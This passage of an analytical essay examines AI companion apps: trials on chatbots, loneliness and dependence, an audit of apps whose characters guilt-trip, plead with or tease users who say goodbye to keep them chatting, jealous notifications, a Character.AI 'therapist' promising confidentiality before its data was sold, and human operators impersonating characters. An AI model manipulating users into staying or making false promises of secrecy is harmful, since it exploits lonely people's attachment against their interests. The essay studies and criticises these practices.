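In a longer test, 314 people chatted for 15 minutes a day for a week, while 362 others only reported how lonely they felt. Each chat lowered loneliness by about six points on average, from 36.6 to 30.7. Straight after chatting, users were also about five points less lonely than the comparison group. But loneliness fell at a similar pace in both groups over the week, so there was no clear sign that the relief from each chat accumulated.

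A trial at the University of British Columbia looked for a lasting change in loneliness. For two weeks, 296 first-semester students either texted a randomly chosen fellow student, talked to a supportive chatbot or wrote one sentence a day in a journal, according to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). Only those who texted another student became less lonely, by around 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The chatbot did no better than the journal. Students who texted each other could also meet in person, which may partly explain the result.

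Six points of relief are worth having for someone who wants company on a bad evening, but they are a weaker reason to buy a yearly plan. These trials provide no evidence that a 15-minute chat does harm.

### The OpenAI and MIT trial

In the largest trial of ChatGPT use so far to measure dependence, researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab recruited 2,539 people to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and 981 finished (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*). The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

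On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less with other people. Neither change can be attributed to ChatGPT, because every group used it and the time of year may have caused them. Dependence started low, averaging 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week.

People who used ChatGPT more each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for participants' starting scores. Phang and colleagues found that the clear changes in dependence and socialising were in the highest tenths of use. Participants chose how long to talk beyond the daily minimum, so the results don't show that heavy use causes loneliness, though they are often taken as evidence that it does. Fang and colleagues say that they can't establish causation.

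Heavy users of an app can be lonelier than other people even if the app makes each of them less lonely. Suppose 1,000 lonely people score 60 on a loneliness scale and 1,000 others score 30. If 40% of the lonely people and 10% of the others become heavy users, and heavy use lowers each person's score by 5 points, the heavy users will average 49 and everyone else 42.

| | Lonely at first | Not lonely at first | Average loneliness afterwards |
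|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 400 people, now at 55 | 100 people, now at 25 | 49 |
| Everyone else | 600 people, still at 60 | 900 people, still at 30 | 42 |

The heavy users are seven points lonelier than everyone else, although the app made each of them less lonely. Fang and colleagues adjusted for people's initial scores, which removes most of this problem but doesn't account for events during the month. Someone whose partner leaves in the second week will probably become lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more, so heavy use will correlate with rising loneliness.

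The same difficulty affects some of the randomised comparisons. For the same amount of daily use, people with a voice chatbot were less lonely and less dependent than people with a text chatbot. But the expressive voice led people to talk for longer, 6.2 minutes a day against 4.4 for text. Someone who used the text chatbot for six minutes a day may therefore have been keener to chat than someone who used the voice chatbot for six minutes, and comparing the two partly undoes the random assignment.

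### A month with a warmer chatbot

Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned people to chatbots that differed in warmth, the feature that worries critics. They built five versions of Meta's Llama model using a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the model's internal activity as it writes, which made each version warmer or more distant by a measured amount. The warm versions expressed emotion and interest in the user, and claimed to have experiences of their own. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In a second trial, another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

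On a 100-point scale, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the distant versions in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Sadness when the conversations ended averaged 6 points higher with the warm versions and rose during the month, mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose access. Their feeling that the chatbot understood them declined.

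Warmth had no detectable effect on wellbeing. Its estimated effect on emotional health was zero, plus or minus 0.05 standard deviations (a measure of how much people ordinarily differ from one another). People assigned to emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than people assigned to political topics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

Enjoyment and attachment both peaked at a moderate warmth setting, 0.5 on a scale where 1 was the warmest, and people found the warmest version somewhat off-putting. When Kirk and colleagues scored 100 other models, the median one released in 2025 scored 0.28, and ordinary chatbots were moving up towards the level where attachment peaked.

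Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency because their sadness at parting rose while their enjoyment fell. Compared with the distant versions, the warm versions added about one such person for every 23 participants. Warm versions combined with emotional topics added about one for every 11, compared with distant versions combined with political topics. "Dependency" is a strong word for this pattern. The classification did not require participants to have tried to stop or come to harm, and some would fit it by chance because both ratings vary from week to week. The pattern is also compatible with Becker and Murphy's rational consumer, who may enjoy a good less overall while valuing the next hour of it more. The trial provides much stronger evidence of attachment without any gain in wellbeing than of dependency.

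### Two weeks without AI

Taking AI away from people who already use it avoids the bias that comes from people choosing whether to start. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, using software that blocked more than thirty assistants.

The people who abstained from AI for two weeks became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the comparison group, a small effect. They saw more people in person and felt better supported, but their mood and general wellbeing didn't measurably change. Two weeks after they could use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations, although only 442 people answered that survey.

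Hardly any of this can have come from giving up a companion, because about 84% of participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and relationships or personal reflection made up 3.2% of the conversations they shared. Some said they had asked friends or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from ChatGPT. So AI may reduce human contact by answering the small questions that give people a reason to talk to each other. Participants who had been using ChatGPT for longer gained more from stopping, but those who used it for more hours a day did not.

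The result may not carry over to companion apps. A Replika user with few friends might become less lonely after two weeks without the app, or she might lose her main source of conversation. Zhao and colleagues also accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, and the most dependent users would have been the most likely to refuse. Participants knew which group they were in and may have made a special effort to see friends.

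### Following users for a year

Folk and Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries four times over a year for *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026). The repeated surveys let them check whether chatbot use or loneliness changed first. When people increased their social use of chatbots, they later reported more emotional isolation, but this result depended on a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but using them more did not lead to a measurable loss of connection. Folk and Dunn call the analysis exploratory and urge caution.

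Loneliness could be both a cause and an effect of chatbot use, since a lonely person might turn to a chatbot and then see less of their friends. One participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of companion users' own accounts, felt sad about confiding in an AI because "it feels like I have no one else". Using the chatbot may have deepened this participant's loneliness or only reminded them of it.

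Zhang and colleagues surveyed their Character.AI users again after about twelve months and found that those who talked to the characters intensively at first tended to keep doing so. People who were still heavily engaged spent less time with others in person, which was in turn associated with lower wellbeing. One standard deviation more interaction went with 0.17 standard deviations less in-person contact, and one standard deviation less contact went with about 0.14 standard deviations lower wellbeing, so the combined link between interaction and wellbeing is weak, at roughly 0.02 standard deviations. The first survey's measures of engagement didn't directly predict wellbeing a year later.

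Zhang and colleagues measured later engagement, in-person contact and later wellbeing in the same survey, so they couldn't establish which changed first. People may have withdrawn from others because they felt low, and then talked to the characters more. Only 439 of the original 1,182 participants took part again, mainly because most of the others had left the website where the researchers had recruited them. The heaviest users were less likely to return, so the follow-up underrepresents the people most relevant to the study.

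Suh and colleagues studied 114 people who had taken part in a five-week experiment in 2024. Those who reported stronger motives for using AI during the experiment, whether to escape problems, find company, be entertained or get things done, had more problematic use a year later. Loneliness and impulsivity didn't reliably predict problematic use. Using AI to manage feelings accounted for much more of the link between motives and problematic use than frequency of use did.

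That last result is partly due to overlap between the questions. Suh and colleagues asked about emotional and problematic use in the same survey, and the scale for problematic use includes turning to the chatbot to relieve anxiety or helplessness. Anyone who uses AI to cope with feelings will therefore score higher on it. The link with motives a year earlier is more convincing, because answers given in 2024 can't have been affected by what happened in 2025.

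### When a few users matter most

These studies mostly report averages, which can hide a large effect on a small group. Suppose a companion app lowers wellbeing by one standard deviation in one user out of 100 and doesn't affect the rest. Among a thousand participants, about ten would be seriously harmed, but average wellbeing would fall by only 0.01 standard deviations. That is far too little to detect in a trial with a margin of 0.05 either way, such as that of Kirk and colleagues.

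A large benefit to a few people could go unnoticed in the same way. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large study of Japanese adults in which companion use was associated with higher wellbeing mainly among the very lonely. If companion use caused the higher wellbeing, a trial on a cross-section of the public would underestimate how much the apps help isolated people. They may also be most at risk of dependence, because they have more reason than others to keep returning to a companion that relieves loneliness.

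Researchers could learn more by recruiting a companion app's heaviest users and offering a random half of them help with cutting down. They would have to measure wellbeing, human contact, spending and failed attempts to stop for at least a year, and watch for anyone harmed by cutting down. The heaviest users are hard to find through a survey panel, but the company could quickly identify them from its usage and payment records.

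## What happens when the customer wants to leave

A heavy user who wants to cut down has to start by ending a conversation. If that isn't enough, she may decide to give up her AI companion altogether. The company usually gains by delaying her in either case. It can also end the relationship itself, by changing the character or closing the app, even though she may want to stay.

### Saying goodbye to a chatbot

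Some people say goodbye to a chatbot before they leave, as they would to a person. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) measured how often this happens by searching conversations for 60 common phrases, such as "gtg" and "ttyl". Farewells appeared in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations with Flourish, a wellness companion. The rate was 11.8% in De Freitas's earlier week-long loneliness trial.

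In the longest conversations, the rate of goodbyes passed 50%. The researchers infer that more engaged users are more likely to say goodbye, but a long conversation also has more messages in which a goodbye phrase could appear. Either way, the company can tell from a goodbye that a user is about to leave while there is still time to reply.

To see how apps use that moment, the researchers audited six popular ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a character and then sent a goodbye. The researchers collected 200 replies from each app and looked for attempts to keep the user talking. Such attempts appeared in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.AI, 13.5% from Chai and none from Flourish. The widely quoted figure of 37% is the average for the first five apps, and including Flourish would lower it to 31%.

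Users may have caused some of this. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and some users of such services deliberately create or seek out possessive ones. That explanation works less well for Replika, where the company supplies the companion. Flourish shows that a companion can let users leave, but unlike the others, it focused on wellbeing, sold no premium extras and belonged to a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose. With only one such app, the audit can't show which difference mattered.

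### Why people stayed, and what it may cost the company

The researchers then ran three experiments with about 3,450 American adults (the paper's abstract says 3,300) to test five of the six tactics they had found. In the first, 1,161 people talked for 15 minutes with a chatbot called Jessie and then had to send a goodbye. Jessie replied with either a neutral farewell or a message based on the audit. Participants could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

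| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds stayed | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | – | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
| Complaint about not getting an answer | 20% | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Hint that there is "one more thing" to say | 16% | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
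| Grabbing the user's arm (in words) | 13% | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | 3% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

The audit shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic. The last column comes from a separate experiment.

The hint worked best, raising the number of messages by more than 14 times the neutral figure, which is the source of the paper's headline claim. That meant about three more messages and 82 more seconds in the chat. Part of the effect may be ordinary conversational habit, since "one more thing" invites an answer and a neutral farewell doesn't need one. Comparing the hint with a harmless question, such as whether the user had plans for the evening, would have shown how much the manipulation added.

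Few people seem to have stayed because they were enjoying themselves. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued after the goodbye, and in about three-quarters of them the participant repeated that they were leaving. Everyone who answered the hint showed curiosity, typically by asking what the chatbot wanted to say. Other tactics made people angry, which led them to write more but not to stay longer, perhaps because they were telling the chatbot off. Many people were polite, including one who offered to come back "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST" after the chatbot described grabbing them by the arm.

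The evidence on anger is weaker than the evidence on curiosity. Participants rated their feelings only after the whole conversation had ended, so a long argument may have made them angry, rather than anger prolonging the argument. In a second experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points out of 100 compared with a neutral farewell, but left enjoyment unchanged. It worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen, so it doesn't depend on long acquaintance.

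In the third experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange with a fictional app. They rated all five tactics as more manipulative than a neutral farewell, but only the pleading, the complaint and the grabbing clearly made them more inclined to quit. The hint did not make them more inclined to quit, criticise the app to others or say the company deserved to be sued. A company that removed only the replies that annoyed customers might therefore keep the hint, which was the most effective tactic. However, people's responses to a fictional app are weak evidence of whether they would cancel a real one.

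The extra time is worth very little by itself. The invented subscriber is worth $195 to an app that earns 15 cents for each hour she uses it, after computing costs, on top of her monthly fee. If she says goodbye once a day and a hint keeps her 82 seconds longer each time, she spends 41 more minutes a month on the app, which earns it about ten cents. A rise in monthly churn from 10% to 10.06% would cancel that gain. If it charged only a flat fee, the company would lose money on the extra minutes.

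These replies therefore make commercial sense mainly if they bring people back more often, which none of the experiments measured. A team might also use them because its managers judge it by session length. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether developers wrote the behaviour into the chatbots' instructions, produced it through training or even knew about it.

Later chatbot tests look for similar behaviour. The grading instructions in *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) list cliffhangers, guilt-tripping about the user's absence and promises to always be available. *CompanionSafe* (2026) includes an example in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite respects a user's wish to leave, but a single dialogue can't show how often it does so. Repeating the 2025 audit on the same six apps would show whether the companies have changed how the apps reply.

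### Calling a customer back

A host earns nothing from a woman who stays at home, so he has to contact her. Phone calls like Yoshi's and trips like Kazushi's take time he could spend on someone else, so he has a reason to give up on unlikely prospects, as Shin did with Takeyama.

The host's free hour in the earlier example had to raise the chance of a customer's return by ten percentage points to pay for itself. If a phone notification costs a company a hundredth of a cent and a returning subscriber is worth $135, sending it is profitable even if it brings back only one person in a million. Companies are restrained mainly by the risk that users may get annoyed and turn notifications off. Notifications can also be as personal as a host's call. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants received notifications expressing jealousy from her AI companion while she was visiting her boyfriend.

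Deleting an app doesn't cancel a subscription bought through Apple's or Google's store, so a user can say goodbye to the companion, delete the app and go on paying for months. As with unused gym memberships, the company has less reason to try to bring back someone who is still paying.

Some obstacles to cancellation have nothing to do with affection. De Freitas and colleagues cite research on websites that make people confirm a deletion by email, allow it only from a desktop computer, or keep the user's data indefinitely afterwards. They also describe buttons that embarrass people for declining an offer, such as "No, I like paying full price". A companion app can add a plea from the character, which is harder to dismiss as a sales message.

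People may find it easier to move on when they end the relationship themselves. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) analysed about 800 posts from five Reddit forums about losing or leaving an AI companion. Users who had ended the relationship asked for less help and wrote more as if it were over. One described rules that included not sending "one last message" and not looking for a replacement character. Another was grateful to the companion for helping them realise that they were transgender, and left because they now wanted to live openly offline.

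Leaving by choice can still be painful. A married man who deleted his app because he was spending more and more time in its fantasy world wrote that he felt empty and broken. People who choose to leave may also have been readier to go, so the comparison can't show that having the choice helped them. The study's figure of more than 80,000 posts about endings is probably too high. An AI model flagged those posts, but when the researchers checked a random sample by hand, only 10% qualified, which would mean about 31,000.

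### Replika in 2023

In early February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika's maker, Luka, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children. That month Luka removed erotic role-play from the app worldwide, including for people who had paid for it. Users described their companions as "cold", "hollow" and "lobotomized", according to Poonsiriwong and colleagues. In March, Luka restored the feature for people who had joined before February.

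Luka had good reason to restrict sexual content, since many users had complained of receiving it when they didn't want it. But it could have stopped the characters from making unwanted advances without changing them for people who had asked for a sexual relationship. A dancer can also refuse something she used to do, but she is deciding about her own body and affects only her own customers, whereas Luka's staff changed every user's companion at once.

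The companions still had the same names and faces, which made the loss hard to interpret. Poonsiriwong and colleagues use the term "ambiguous loss" for cases in which someone is neither clearly present nor clearly gone. They found that users who thought such a change was reversible often kept trying to repair the companion. One user repeatedly loaded old conversations into a chatbot and described this as an addiction to a "cyclical sequence of pain". But Replika users who hoped for a reversal in 2023 were right, so telling them to accept that their companion had gone would have been bad advice. Only Luka could have told them whether the change was permanent.

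The makers of another companion app, Soulmate, shut it down later that year. Its users knew it was closing, and some organised digital funerals.

### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Its income didn't cover the cost of running the platform, and it had large legal bills, Dupré (2026) reported in Futurism. Earlier that year it had settled lawsuits from families who blamed its chatbots for harming their children, some of whom had died by suicide. The company's assets included its brand, its AI models and its users' conversations.

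On 14 October, 40 attorneys general jointly asked for protections for users in any sale, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). They noted that Character.AI had voluntarily restricted children's access to some features and that a buyer could lift those restrictions.

A month later, Character.AI chose an opening bid of $10 million from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company created in Delaware the day before. The contract the two companies signed on 16 November required a court order that would let users' chats move to the buyer without anyone's further consent and would protect the buyer from claims over earlier conversations (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*). Character.AI's promises to the buyer about privacy and age checks expired when the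 sale closed. The buyer made no commitments about privacy or safety after that.

In late November, 42 attorneys general objected to a plan to auction Character.AI users' private chats. The sale covered more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million registered to minors, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users' Private Chats* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say* that the data included IP addresses and the risk scores Character.AI had given some users. In some of the chats, people had discussed suicidal thoughts or eating disorders with characters that posed as therapists. Character.AI had told users in its privacy policy that it did not sell personal information for money. The attorneys general said the deal would not require the buyer to follow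 that policy or honour requests to delete data.

A Character.AI "therapist" made an even stronger promise when consumer groups tested it: "Anything you share here stays just between you and me. That's a promise." Jones (2026) quotes this in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* and argues that the court should pause the sale because the company may have built its models from data it had no right to use. The court had ordered an independent privacy expert to review any sale of user data, according to North Carolina's attorney general, cited in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026).

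Smirks and Pangs won the December auction with a bid of more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won a separate licence to some of the technology, along with certain legal claims, for $20 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.AI denied that it was selling data to a data buyer. It said the new owner would keep the platform running, and that chats would move with it so users could keep their characters. The transfer would exclude the accounts and data of users under 18. The sale still needed court approval, with a hearing due on 7 and 8 December.

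Excluding children's data meets one of the main objections, but the data sold may still include children who gave a false age. The announcement also describes the buyer as committed to high standards of safety and privacy, but this commitment protects users only if the court or the contract makes it binding. The bid, which also covers the brand and the models, comes to less than $2 for each American adult's account. At that price, the buyer could recover its money from modest subscription income, but might also be tempted to find other uses for the conversations.

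### When a host changes clubs

A host who moves to another club can invite his regulars to follow him, and a customer who wants to leave can ignore his message. The old club keeps records of her bills, but most of what she told her host is only in his memory. In the Character.AI sale, the new owner gets the platform, the characters and a written record of what users told them, and users who do nothing are transferred as well.

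Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe users who try to move a companion to another service by exporting their chats, summarizing the companion's personality and loading both into the new service. One wrote, "We started on GPT, and now he's running in Kindroid". The companion may sound different on another company's model, but an export at least gives the user an alternative to accepting whatever her current company does next, which Akemi did not have when her host, Seiya, left her.

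### What a good ending would require

A character can easily end a single conversation well by returning the goodbye and leaving any further thoughts for the next visit, as Flourish did in the audit. But if someone mentions suicide before leaving, a reply that keeps them talking or directs them to help may be justified, so a rule against prolonging conversations would need an exception for emergencies.

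Companies find it harder to help users end the relationship, because they lose customers. Poonsiriwong and colleagues designed mock-up screens in which the companion, drawn as a cloud, proposes a farewell once the user has made progress, for example by contacting a friend despite social anxiety. It tells the user that "the things you practiced here" will leave with them. The researchers found no major platform with such a planned ending. Therapists have a professional duty to end treatment that no longer helps, but a companion app sells companionship rather than treatment, and a contented user could take the suggestion to leave as a rejection. An emotional farewell could also give users another reason to stay. A safer minimum would be to let users cancel, export their chats and delete them from one screen, without comment from the character, and to send no notifications afterwards.

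When a company ends or sells its service, users need notice, time to save their conversations and a refund for any months they have paid for but can't use. A bankrupt company may have no money for this, so it would have to set some aside while still solvent. If Character.AI were sold in bankruptcy, a current user might want the new owner to have her chats, because her character would otherwise lose its history, while someone who stopped using the app two years ago would gain nothing from the transfer. Asking each user before moving their data would serve both, but many former users would never reply. The buyer would then get fewer accounts and would probably bid less, leaving less money for creditors.

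## From hired message-writers to software

When a host moves to another club, he takes with him most of what his customers told him. Companies that sell text conversations avoided this loss long before software could converse well. They invented a woman, kept a file on each man who wrote to her, and had whichever worker was on shift reply in her name. Customers could stay attached to her for years, even as the workers were replaced.

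### One character, many writers

A reporter for the Bureau of Investigative Journalism took a job with Texting Factory, one of nine companies he and his colleagues found hiring people to write for sex-chat sites (*‘Please Acknowledge the Dick’*, 2023). His first character was Julie, an unhappily married 26-year-old. An 83-year-old man wanted her to phone him, and the previous operator had already told him it was too soon. Writing as Julie, the reporter said she had had bad experiences after giving out her number and felt safer on the site. As soon as he sent this, the conversation disappeared from his screen. He was now playing a 58-year-old woman, talking to a 62-year-old man about the time he realised his partner was sleeping with someone else.

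Operators had five minutes for each reply. Beside the conversation, they saw photographs of the character, her invented likes and dislikes, and notes on the customer's job, marriage and spare time, so that they wouldn't ask him something she should remember. Each message had to be at least 75 characters long, refer to something in the conversation or the notes, and end with a question. The company scored operators on how well they got men to write back. Other workers wrote the profiles or sent opening messages, which often proposed a meeting. No meeting ever took place, so the operators who took over had to invent excuses such as dentist's appointments and broken phones.

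Customers paid more than $1 for each message they sent, and operators earned about six cents for each one they wrote. If the two sides wrote equally often, operators received less than 6% of what customers paid, whereas taxi-dancers and hosts kept about half. Althea (not her real name), an operator in the Philippines, aimed for 300 messages a day, which would have earned her about $18 at the average rate.

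The sites carried a disclaimer, and Texting Factory's training assumed that customers knew the characters were fictional. The training also told operators never to reveal that they were paid to chat. If a man asked directly whether the woman was real, operators were to say she was "here to chat and physical contact is not possible". When the reporters posed as a customer on one site and asked, they got a message promising that the character was who she claimed to be. One man had been writing to the same character for three years. The reporters concluded that most customers believed the women were real, but they relied on operators' accounts and the conversations they saw, and didn't survey customers.

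### Flirtation without a writer

A dating site can automate an opening message more easily than a conversation, because it can charge the customer before he finds out whether anyone will answer. Ashley Madison, a site for people seeking affairs, used automated messages to goad customers into paying to reply, as Goldman (2025) recalls in *OnlyFans Defeats “Chatter Scam” Claim*. In 2016 its owner agreed to pay $1.6 million to settle a case brought by several states and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency. They had accused it of, among other things, luring men with fake profiles of women.

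Match Group, which owns several dating services, used likes from existing accounts rather than inventing admirers. It notified people that someone liked them to get them to return or subscribe, which Chen and Hiniker call a "fake love" practice. The FTC sued in 2019, alleging that many of the admirers were accounts Match had already flagged as likely scams, and that people bought almost 500,000 subscriptions within a day of getting such a notice. A judge dismissed that part of the case in 2022 under Section 230, a law that generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. A permanent order now restricts deceptive advertising by Match and requires clearer disclosures and simpler cancellation.

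### Writing as an OnlyFans performer

Chatters on OnlyFans write in the name of a real person, whom fans can see in photographs and videos. Popular performers hire chatters because they can't answer every fan themselves. In a class action described by Court Watch, two subscribers from Illinois pointed to a performer with 700,000 fans. Sending each fan one message, at ten seconds per message, would take her 243 eight-hour days. Wired's *Your online girlfriend is a workforce* (2024) argues that even a modestly popular performer can't keep up. One top earner, quoted in *The labor market for OnlyFans chatters* (2024), said the chat specialists her agency supplied were "a huge deal for me".

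The performer makes the pictures and gives an agency access to her account. The agency assigns each chatter the inboxes of three or four performers for an eight-hour shift, according to Vice. The chatter can see what a fan has written and bought, replies in the performer's voice and steers the conversation towards a sale. Some chatters work from scripts. Rob, a former chatter quoted in *Sex workers, ‘chatters’ and the dark art of deception on OnlyFans*, had short ones for different fetishes. Fans who later sued OnlyFans alleged that some agencies' scripts set out a routine for getting as much money as possible from each customer, and that special software let a whole team work from one account.

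A woman in the Philippines told the BBC that she had earned less than $2 an hour, working eight hours a day, five days a week (Vallance, *‘Icky and heartbreaking’*). That comes to less than about $350 a month. She had to sell hundreds of dollars' worth of pictures and videos in each shift and was paid less than $16 for it, which is under 8% of sales even if she sold only $200 worth. A later agency paid her more, but still less than $4 an hour. An account manager at a Miami agency told Vice that she took 15% to 25% of the earnings of four performers, who made up to £16,000 a month. If that figure is for each performer, the highest earner alone could bring her £2,400 to £4,000 a month.

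One agency boss argued that "no one is getting stooged, 'cause they're still getting what they want". That may be true of a fan who wants a photograph, but it's less true of J. Fry, one of the Illinois plaintiffs, who joined mainly for friendly conversation and to share pictures of his cooking. He grew suspicious when the replies contained errors and contradictions. Both plaintiffs say they would have paid less, or not subscribed, had they known who was writing. They have a financial reason to say so, and they offered no proof that a chatter had written to them. But agencies evidently expect fans to care who is writing, since their chatters don't sign their own names.

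Some performers now use software instead of chatters, according to a Reuters story carried by Interaksyon, *AI bots talk dirty so OnlyFans stars don’t have to* (2026). *Flirty OnlyFans promoters on X may be using AI to appear human* (Arntz, 2026) describes accounts whose personalised replies and voice notes make it hard to tell a person from a chatbot. Fans who think the performer wrote these software-written messages are mistaken, just as they were when chatters wrote them.

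### A man who may have played a machine

Asia (2025), in *The Emotional Labor Behind AI Intimacy*, describes doing similar work from a single room in Nairobi. He interviewed seven colleagues for the essay, which he wrote for the Data Workers' Inquiry, a project that publishes workers' research into their own industry. He had trained to work in air cargo but couldn't find a job in it. He answered an advertisement for a "text chat operator" that didn't mention flirting.

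Asia played three to five characters at a time, and on the same day might play a 24-year-old lesbian student and a 30-year-old gay man. He earned five cents a message and couldn't refuse or skip a conversation. Because of a secrecy agreement, he let his wife believe he did technical support. He typed "I love you" to strangers three metres from where she and the children slept. He also helped run church services and felt like a liar there.

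The company periodically tested whether its operators were bots, presumably because it worried that people paid by the message would let software write for them. When it asked Asia to prove he was human, he panicked and instead defended the character he was playing, writing about "my" periods and "my" dating experiences.

Some customers also asked whether he was real. He came to suspect that they had signed up for an AI companion and that he was impersonating it. He thought the company was probably also using his messages to train the software that would replace him. In his preface, he describes impersonating and training AI companions as part of his job, but his essay makes clear that the company never confirmed either. His evidence, such as recorded messages, speed targets and hidden handovers between operators, would fit an ordinary paid chat site just as well. His account of the work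 is more convincing because it closely matches what operators elsewhere told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, including the pay per message.

### What the court said about OnlyFans' promises

Fans have sued over chatters several times, and by March 2026 none had won, according to Vallance. In July 2024, a group of fans filed *N.Z. v. Fenix International* in a federal court in California against OnlyFans' parent company and several agencies. According to *OnlyFans Lawsuit Alleges Subscribers Unknowingly Talk with Paid 'Chatters'*, they alleged that the site sold authentic contact with performers while chatters, often in the Philippines or Venezuela, impersonated the performers and kept up the pretence when questioned. They later argued that OnlyFans must have known, partly because it could see people logging in to the same account from many places.

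The court dismissed the case in December 2025 but let the fans try again, and on 19 May 2026 it dismissed most of their claims for good. At this stage a judge assumes the fans' account of the facts is true, so neither ruling decides whether anyone impersonated a performer. The legal scholar Rebecca Tushnet goes through the second ruling claim by claim in *contract, 230, and lack of specificity defeat “chat scam” claims against OnlyFans* (2026).

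The contract claims failed largely because of OnlyFans' terms of service. OnlyFans invited fans to subscribe with the words "Direct message with this user", but those words weren't in the terms, which it defined as the entire agreement. OnlyFans did promise in the terms to use reasonable care and skill. The fans argued that it broke this promise by letting agencies use chatters, but the court replied that their reading would oblige OnlyFans to monitor its users. OnlyFans also requires performers to be individuals and to safeguard their accounts, but its agreement with them doesn't let fans enforce those rules.

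The fraud claim against OnlyFans failed because the company had explicitly disclosed that third parties might be involved. Internet Cases' *OnlyFans “chatter” fraud case survives in part* adds that the plaintiffs hadn't specified which false statements each had seen and relied on. Their racketeering claims failed partly because they couldn't show that OnlyFans and the agencies had coordinated.

The court said that Section 230 doesn't protect OnlyFans from claims about its own promises to fans that they could chat "1 on 1" with performers and build "genuine" and "authentic" connections. It reasoned that the duty to keep such a promise comes from the promise itself, even if the company could keep it by policing other people's messages. OnlyFans avoided these claims because of its contract and disclosures, so a company that wrote the same promises into its terms of service would have a weaker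 defence.

The surviving claim falls under the Video Privacy Protection Act, which forbids video services to reveal who watched what. The fans had plausibly alleged that agencies showed their names, faces and purchases to chatters. The court also allowed the plaintiffs to amend an unfair-competition claim against the agencies and two contract claims against OnlyFans. By early December 2026, there was no public sign of an amended complaint or an appeal. In June an appeals court revived a separate suit over OnlyFans' automatic renewals, according to Mealey's *9th Circuit Revives Unfair Renewals Suit Against OnlyFans Operators* (2026). In Illinois, another judge ruled that subscribers suing over the direct-message feature must go to English courts, according to Bloomberg Law's *OnlyFans Sheds Suit Over Direct Message Feature on Forum Grounds* (2025).

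Goldman expects many more lawsuits from people who thought they were talking to a human but were talking to AI. A companion app that says it is AI avoids that complaint. But the company behind it would have a harder time than OnlyFans did blaming an agency for what a character wrote, because the company's own software produces the messages, even when a user invented the character.

### When the app admits it is software

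When Asia typed "I love you" as one of his characters, the customer could wrongly conclude that the character existed, that she had written the message, and that its writer loved him. An app that discloses that it is software, as some laws now require, corrects the first two beliefs. But it may still imply that it loves the user, and add that the character needs the user or will always be loyal.

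Chen and Hiniker describe companions that expressed needs of their own. They also describe Nika AI, an app in which, once a conversation passes fifty exchanges, the companion writes a journal entry about how it felt. Chen and Hiniker propose the term "relationship-based deceptive patterns" for designs that exploit people's impulse to build and look after relationships to benefit the product at the user's expense.

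A companion's expressions of affection can be defended as fiction. Nobody accuses an actor of lying when he declares his love on stage, and a user who sets up a romance has in effect asked her companion to say that it missed her. This is probably a fair description for many users. The defence is weaker when the character's feelings give the user a reason to do something, such as stay up late or buy an upgrade, because a theatre audience isn't expected to do anything in response to the actor's declaration. The experiments with goodbyes also suggest that a companion's plea can work on someone who doesn't believe it, so ending the deception wouldn't necessarily end the pressure.

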